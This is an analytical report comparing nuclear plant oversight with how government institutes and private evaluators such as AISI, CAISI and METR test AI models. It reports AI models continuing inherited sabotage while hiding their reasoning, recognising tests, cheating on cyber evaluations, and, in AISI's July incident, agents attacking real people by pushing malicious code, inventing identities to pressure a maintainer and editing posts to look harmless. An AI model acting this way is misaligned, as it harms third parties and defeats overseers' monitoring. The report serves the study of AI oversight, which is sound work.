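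The Davis-Besse plant is a smaller example. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluations of 56 plants with the NRC's public assessments. It said the NRC had ignored three of INPO's five findings at Davis-Besse and contradicted the other two. The NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin (1994), sent a senator the results of a detailed review, which concluded that INPO and the NRC substantially agreed. One of the supposedly ignored findings was a minor inaccuracy in measuring workers' radiation doses, and another concerned late reports to INPO's own database. But the review also found that an NRC supervisor had not read the INPO evaluation, although the agency's procedures required it, and that supervisors at other sites had made similar omissions. Public Citizen was mostly wrong about safety at the plant, but its complaint exposed a fault in how the NRC used confidential reports.

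Outside scrutiny of one risk can also draw attention away from others. The cooling hearings concentrated on large pipe breaks, and the Kemeny Commission later criticised the NRC for being so preoccupied with such breaks that it neglected smaller accidents. The campaigners reinforced this emphasis, but they were not solely to blame, because the agency's own rules shared it.

The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire is better evidence of expensive delay. Its builders finished the first reactor in 1986, but the NRC did not give it a full-power licence until 1990. The main dispute was over evacuation plans, in which Massachusetts refused to take part. The plant's lead owner went bankrupt in 1988 with a finished reactor it could not use. People living near a crowded beach had good reason to ask how they would evacuate, but four years was a long time to take to settle the matter.

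Any comparison with private review should include both this kind of delay and the shutdowns that follow when private review fails. Davis-Besse stood idle for two years after workers found the hole. The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, compared with roughly $60 million for a routine refuelling stop. In Japan, TEPCO had to shut down its reactors for fresh inspections after the 2002 scandal, and the Tokyo region came close to a power shortage in the summer of 2003, according to Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation*.

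## How government institutes test unreleased AI models

The law lets NRC inspectors enter a nuclear plant unannounced. The American and British institutes, CAISI and AISI, can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them. Developers have mostly agreed, partly because the institutes employ or can borrow specialists in weapons and hacking whom a company would struggle to hire.

### The agreements

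Anthropic and OpenAI made the first US testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI was then the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, called them the first of their kind. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit his directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST described the terms only broadly, so outsiders can't tell what the renegotiation changed.

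By November 2026 the office had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. The office published nearly all of its work so far under the older name, CAISI.

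AISI had begun testing models before release by early 2024. It has partnerships with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and it announced one with Microsoft on the same day that CAISI did. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. That winter they published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### What happens in a test

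The developer first gives the institute access to a finished or nearly finished model, and often to a version with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Testers can attack the normal version separately to see how well its safeguards hold. In 2025 the AI Security Institute reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, although the effort its experts needed to get around safeguards for some kinds of request differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

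Much of the testing consists of giving models tasks and counting successes. AISI's cyber suite has 95 "capture the flag" tasks at four levels of difficulty, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI also runs longer simulated attacks on whole networks, and GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one.

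Because AISI tests models from several rival companies, it can also track how fast the field is advancing. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

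CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, because a good test question about a weapon may contain a secret, and only somebody with a clearance can judge whether the model answered it correctly. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes.

The institute then tells the developer what it found. In an encouraging example that OpenAI described in September 2025, CAISI had received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later found two new security flaws in it. OpenAI's other defences seemed to make the flaws useless, but CAISI's testers got around those defences by also hijacking the agent. Their attack worked about half the time and could have let a criminal control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within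 one business day.

A bug of this kind is the easiest finding for a company to act on, because it takes little work to fix and no one argues for keeping it. A finding that a new model is too dangerous to release, or that it sometimes deceives people, is much harder for the developer to act on.

### A test for sabotage

In April 2026 AISI published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which reports its tests of Anthropic's models. The results were much harder to turn into a fix. AI companies increasingly use their own models for safety research, so a model that quietly did it badly could make its successors less safe.

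Anthropic gave AISI versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 before release, and AISI tested them alongside the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI wrote 297 scenarios in which the model worked alone as a research agent inside an AI company. The scenarios differed in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether the work threatened the model's continued operation. Other language models searched the records for sabotage, and people reviewed the cases the models flagged.

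None of the four models started sabotaging the work on its own. The two newest almost never refused to help with safety research, though earlier models had often refused.

In a harder version of the test, AISI used a separate model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, cut it off at various points, and presented it to the tested model as that model's own past work. The model could report the problem or carry on with the sabotage. Mythos Preview carried on in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview carried on after earlier reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning did not match its visible output 65% of the time, so a user would have seen work that looked innocent. The figure was 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI did not know why.

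The 7% doesn't estimate how often Mythos Preview would commit sabotage in practice, because a model in real use will seldom inherit a half-finished sabotage attempt. It could happen, though, where several models share a job. The zero in the first test needs equal caution, because all four models could reliably distinguish AISI's scenarios from real use when asked. They may not have done so unasked, but a model that did might behave well only during the test.

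A nuclear company is not allowed to warn its staff that an inspector has arrived. AISI has trouble enforcing a similar rule, because a model can tell from the test environment that it is being tested. That same month, AISI reported putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed test environment. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's first attempts to prevent this.

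AISI did not report that Anthropic changed either model because of the sabotage results, though Anthropic may have made changes without disclosing them publicly. Readers know about the weakness but not whether Anthropic fixed it. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, each INPO team has to check whether the previous team's recommendations worked.

### What the institutes do not see

A pre-release test examines a model at one moment, near the end of its training. Testers don't normally watch the training, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour what the developer might already know from its records. Their results can also understate what a model can do. AISI found that agents could solve harder tasks when they were allowed more computing power, and an attacker might use more than a tester did.

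Another gap is the testing of how AI companies use their own models internally. AISI's 297 scenarios imitated work inside an AI company because AISI wasn't there to observe that work. It has begun to get closer, and in July 2026 it described attacks it had staged on the monitoring systems that some developers use to watch their own models.

Neither institute has announced any general right to read a company's internal messages, interview its staff or attend meetings where managers decide on a release. At Davis-Besse, the best evidence was in internal records, including engineers' notes on red boric acid deposits and records of a modification the company kept postponing. Tests of an AI model would not reveal that its developer had repeatedly postponed a repair to its monitoring system.

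The two institutes also look for different dangers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's task is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is not among these examples. CAISI does look for hidden malicious behaviour, but in foreign adversaries' systems.

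AISI covers cyber, biological and chemical risks too. It also tests whether models can copy themselves, deliberately underperform in tests or sabotage research. In 2025, it examined an unreleased Claude Opus 4.5 for *Investigating models for misalignment*. If a developer denies AISI access, CAISI's published remit doesn't require CAISI to test for those behaviours.

### What the public gets to read

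AISI publishes a lot, including results that embarrass particular developers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the reports NIST lists are largely about Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI could test them without their developers' agreement and had no confidential information to protect. Oddly, Americans can therefore read more about these tests than about CAISI's tests of models from companies that agreed to testing.

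CAISI still issues guidance under its new name. It is taking comments until February 2027 on how to measure the extra help AI gives people attempting dangerous tasks, and it has set out practices for handling incidents during training and testing. This guidance covers how other testers should work but doesn't disclose what CAISI found in any particular American model.

### AISI's accident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute's own testing went wrong in July 2026. The institute was comparing two simulated networks by having AI agents try to break into them, in 122 runs with seven models. The agents had open internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

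Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The worst sequence began when an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

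OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in a single run. According to OpenAI (2026), it reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public, and it made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The server never worked as intended.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But one such run could cause others, so these rates are a poor guide to how often either model would go out of bounds on its own. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

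AISI admitted several mistakes. Some task instructions contained errors that led the agent to conclude it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, though it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had named the simulated networks as targets without telling the agents how they could use the internet. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. It also had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the trouble started, it had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

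The agents' activity began on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran. AISI noticed only on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then contained the incident within roughly an hour, as it has stressed. OpenAI said AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

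AISI still did better than most of the nuclear bodies on this point. It published within about a week of finding the problem, named its own errors and asked METR, a private evaluator, for an independent review. It also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. By contrast, the public still doesn't know what INPO found or missed at Davis-Besse.

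The case is weaker evidence that AISI would always admit its mistakes. Keeping quiet would have been difficult, because the malicious code was on a public website, a stranger had already caught it, and AISI had to tell GitHub and the affected users. How AISI handled a mistake that left no trace outside the institute, such as a badly marked test that let a dangerous model pass, would be better evidence of its candour.

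AISI promised live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. In October it published an update on the security changes and a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Anthropic planned its own assessment of the records. AISI also began testing for the behaviour deliberately. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported that OpenAI had by then released the model, its first to reach its own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

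OpenAI responded to the July incident by reviewing how it works with outside testers, including how it assesses their requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. Some tightening is clearly sensible, but developers could use the accident as a reason to give testers weaker versions of a model, which would make the tests less informative.

### The June 2026 order

The US government's newest testing scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). President Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed over concerns that it might hurt American competitiveness. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the time for government review had shrunk from 90 days to 30 when he signed the order on 2 June.

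The order created a secret test of how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. These partners are meant to use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

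The scheme applies only to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was ordinary at hacking but dangerous in biology or badly misaligned. It gives CAISI no named role. The heads of the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they need only consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

Some officials had compared their early plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reported that Trump ruled this out. The order specifically avoids authorising any compulsory licence or approval before release, so even if the NSA decided that a model was extremely dangerous, the order would give it no power to stop the model's release.

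The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside body to catch its mistakes. The Federation proposed that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluations, since they already do classified work and don't depend on money from AI developers. It also wanted NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra reviewer would use up some of the 30 days, but both requests are modest and neither would require publishing the secret test.

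The White House completed its framework for testing unreleased AI models in August but did not publish it, and a non-profit group, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records. The government handed over 132 pages in September, which Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* showed the framework only "very partly". The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

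### Pressure without a law

A developer that wants government contracts or wants to avoid trouble may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. Marcus described the framework as a way to evaluate which models can be released, and thought Trump was regulating AI while denouncing regulation.

*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argued that since June the government had moved from stopping releases to favoring some companies over others. According to the post, the government was among the first testers of GPT-6 Astra and helped write the rules for who could use the biology capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In September Lutnick told Axios that "we trust Anthropic", because the company had done what the government asked. Two days later a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a "supply chain risk", a label it had received in March after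 refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

A blog is weak evidence for how officials make these decisions. But if its account is roughly right, developers face real pressure that has little to do with published safety standards. The NRC can also close a plant, but it has to issue an order and give reasons that the company can challenge. An AI company has no such procedure if it loses a minister's trust, and one that is trusted might get lenient treatment for reasons unrelated to its models.

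### The British debate on compulsory testing

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make AISI more independent of ministers. The government postponed the bill in 2025.

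The weakness of the voluntary system became clear in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that AISI would reportedly not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. This came about seven weeks after AISI disclosed its accident. The timing alone doesn't show that the disclosure led the companies to withhold their models, but a tester that depends on voluntary access has to worry that it will lose that access if it is candid about its own failures.

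A legal duty would remove that worry and treat rival developers alike. The main objection is that Britain has limited leverage over American companies, which could delay releasing their models in Britain. A company acting under compulsion might also provide only what the law requires, whereas AISI's best work has depended on engineers who helped it willingly and on model versions with the safeguards removed. The US government would probably object too. CAISI, AISI's closest partner, has the official task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

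These are reasons to write the law carefully, for instance by specifying which versions of a model a developer must supply. They are weaker reasons to have no law, since in September the voluntary system was apparently failing to provide even the models.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Developers sometimes report dangers to the government that no institute's test has found. Anthropic and OpenAI privately told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

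The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The case for confidentiality is very strong here, since publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it would mostly help criminals. But confiding in the NSA is awkward, because it both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay unrepaired. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

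## What private evaluators have learned from access to AI companies

Government testers mostly see a finished model. Private evaluators have sometimes seen more, including internal reports and records of past tests, and one group now works inside a company. The best documented cases involve METR, a non-profit evaluator that has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low, but twice in 2026 it thought Anthropic's evidence was too weak to show this.

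### Four depths of access

An evaluator with no special access can use the released model and read what its developer has published. Even this access can provide useful evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, its evidence included its own measurement of how long a software task the model could complete. But an evaluator without special access often can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or a filter is blocking it, and can't test a model that the company uses only in-house.

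The next step is to test a version of the model without safeguards, as CAISI and AISI often do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cybersecurity tests.

An evaluator with access to internal documents and interviews can compare what the company publishes with what its staff tell one another. The best evidence at Davis-Besse was in internal records like these. But the company usually chooses which documents the evaluator sees, which weakens the comparison.

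The deepest access is a continuing presence inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six people, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Akinai (2026) reported on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that they can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company gave them hardware and a place to work. A month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators should be able to watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk directly to employees.

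This is the nearest thing in AI to a resident inspector, except that METR's team is there by invitation.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

Deep access doesn't guarantee independent judgement. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had deep access and still trusted the company to deal with the reactor lid. Brundage and colleagues therefore use four "AI Assurance Levels" to grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

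At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 was the best existing practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

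They also want every audit to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A change to a model can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, whereas a reactor's design changes slowly.

The case for auditing is that publishing more cannot by itself produce well-founded trust. Developers have good reason to keep some information secret, and much of the evidence means little to non-experts. Readers are also right to distrust a company's assessment of itself, since self-assessment has had poor results in other industries. Someone independent therefore has to read the private evidence and publish a conclusion, as a financial auditor does.

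That is a good argument for keeping some of the evidence private. It leaves open how much, and who should decide.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. The most capable was Model 2, an internal model slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

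Anthropic based its argument on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm. It considered it very unlikely that a model had severe, undetected misalignment affecting all its behaviour. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depended heavily on the claim that no such model existed, which is hard to prove. Anthropic listed several weaknesses in its own case, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer.

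On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have employee-like access because Anthropic had engaged them before announcing it.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

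These reasons matter more than the verdict. Suppose an inspector says that a small research reactor is safe because it holds too little fuel to do much damage. The neighbours still don't know whether the containment building works, and the inspector's reason no longer holds once someone installs a larger core. AI companies make a similar change several times a year when they release more capable models. By the time METR's review appeared, the models it covered were three months out of date and Anthropic had released another, Opus 5.

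The reviewers also saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the published version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### What a public reader could work out

Anthropic left some information that looked bad in the public version of its risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary on that version, discusses an instance in which unrestricted AI agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also admitted that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. From these admissions alone, a reader might reasonably have concluded that the company was probably publishing the worst.

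The public learned from METR's review that there were further examples, which concerned monitoring and made Anthropic look worse. Without the review, a careful reader would probably have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake.

The public still could not tell how many examples there were, how serious they were or whether Anthropic had fixed the problems. Outsiders also could not judge why Anthropic withheld the examples. It may have had an excellent reason, because describing how something got past a monitor could help an intruder, or another model, do it again. But the examples would also be embarrassing. A court eventually considered whether General Electric wanted to keep the Reed report secret for commercial reasons or merely to avoid embarrassment, but nobody has the job of making that judgment about Anthropic's risk report.

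METR's agreement with Anthropic is also weaker support than it looks, because METR would almost certainly have missed any fault that Anthropic's internal report left out. METR's criticisms do not have this problem, because the evidence for them came from Anthropic, which had no reason to make its monitoring look worse than it was.

### Reviews of automated research

Anthropic's risk reports also consider whether AI could take over research and development, including the work of building better AI. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and objected to much of it.

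Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey proved little, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR further objected that AI could create danger by greatly speeding up research long before it could do all of the work.

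METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, such as METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. So although METR had seen private material, its confidence came largely from public evidence and evidence it had gathered itself. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that took account of the expected changes. It asked readers to rely on the first. Publishing both versions lets readers see what a company changed after criticism, and INPO has never offered the public anything like this.

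METR later looked at the subject again with much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more useful than one about the overall risk, because an early warning is worth having only while the risk is still low.

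On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

### What a company may remove

The three autumn publications appeared under different terms:

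| METR's publication | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights before publication | Effect of the redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes of wording, clarity and method after Anthropic's comments |
| Automated R&D review, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
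| Research acceleration study, 5 November | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review had the cleanest result despite having the worst terms. But even an unused veto can affect a review, because reviewers who know the company can block publication may word their findings more cautiously. METR said it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check, which is easy to believe because those conclusions were harsh.

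Boero's headline in October was that Anthropic would not be able to silence the six evaluators, which is true of their conclusions. In November, METR was free to publish its overall views on risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But a reader who wanted to check those views got a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

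The right to disclose redactions is probably the most valuable term in these agreements. The NRC had no such right over INPO's evaluations, so the public could not learn even that one contained something alarming. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see exactly what the public would miss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. If METR is honest and competent, that statement helps readers judge how much the redactions matter.

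### A fault that turned up on the way to METR

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

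In August, while gathering transcripts to send to METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the earlier search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

METR did not discover this incident, and Anthropic might have found it eventually. But Anthropic looked again at work it had considered finished because it had to give complete files to an outsider. Outside evaluators also had a part in the incident, since one evaluation partner had built all four tests that went wrong.

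*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman 2026) describes gaps found during a three-week outside test involving METR. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

### Two days at OpenAI

Evaluators have often had very little time. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents in 2026, it was originally scheduled to spend two days on the company's premises. The data it received had limitations, and OpenAI invited it back twice to examine more data and run further experiments. OpenAI had restricted even its own employees' access to the unreleased model mostly responsible for the incident, which may partly explain OpenAI's caution with METR.

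OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits. But METR needed an invitation for each one, and an investigator that needs permission to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. For comparison, INPO's teams used to spend about a month reviewing a plant's data and visiting the plant, and their engineers already knew that kind of machine well.

### Who sets the terms and who pays

The developer and the evaluator negotiate access between themselves. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But when it announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

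According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither source exists yet. METR, by contrast, is a non-profit that takes donations. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. The proposed licensing laws should settle which other ties disqualify an evaluator.

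*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argued that METR has too few people, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it.

Gyges wrote this before METR published its autumn reviews, which count against the first charge. An evaluator that was too close to Anthropic would probably not have called its evidence far from adequate. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Anthropic can send its evaluators away, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. METR can criticise Anthropic in public, which may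 be enough while the company wants to look responsible, but it cannot make Anthropic fix the monitoring.

### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, made a different objection. Cotra, who studies risks from AI, sees a useful role for outside evaluators but thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Financial auditors check standard claims by settled methods, but AI companies do not make claims about loss of control in any standard form, and nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra argues that the field can't develop proper standards while relying on judgements that outsiders can't examine. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model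 is safe*, also reported doubts about the state of the science, as well as about the evaluators' independence.

Nuclear history supports Cotra here. Physicists were able to find the mistake about cancer deaths in the Reactor Safety Study because the draft was public, and a single confidential reviewer might well have missed it.

METR's November study makes it harder to argue that one trusted reader is enough. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. If the evidence had been clear, most others would have agreed with a competent reader's account of it. A second opinion is worth much more when the evidence is ambiguous, and the redactions prevent one.

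As a partial step, Anthropic could let a second team with no connection to METR read the same redacted evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusion. This wouldn't require publishing anything that would help Anthropic's competitors.

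## How AI evaluators would be licensed, paid and kept independent

METR and Accenture each work inside Anthropic on terms they negotiated with the company. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed plan for replacing such private deals with law. The bill would license evaluators, give them a right to inspect the largest developers, and let the government suspend a dangerous model.

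Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and hoped to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

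### Who would be reviewed

The bill sorts developers by size:

| Class of developer | Threshold | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | None, but must publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Yearly audit |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Yearly audit and continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

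The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, the written plan for how it will manage catastrophic risks. The licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO), judges whether that framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Its assessment covers models the company uses only in-house as well as those it sells.

The thresholds address the common industry complaint that safety rules burden small companies most. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement of the bill, smaller innovators could spend their time building technology. But a developer would need review only if it met both the revenue and spending thresholds. One that spent $20 billion on a model and kept it for its own use, with almost no sales, would need neither kind of review. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

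### What a licence requires

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would check that companies correct faults. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry.

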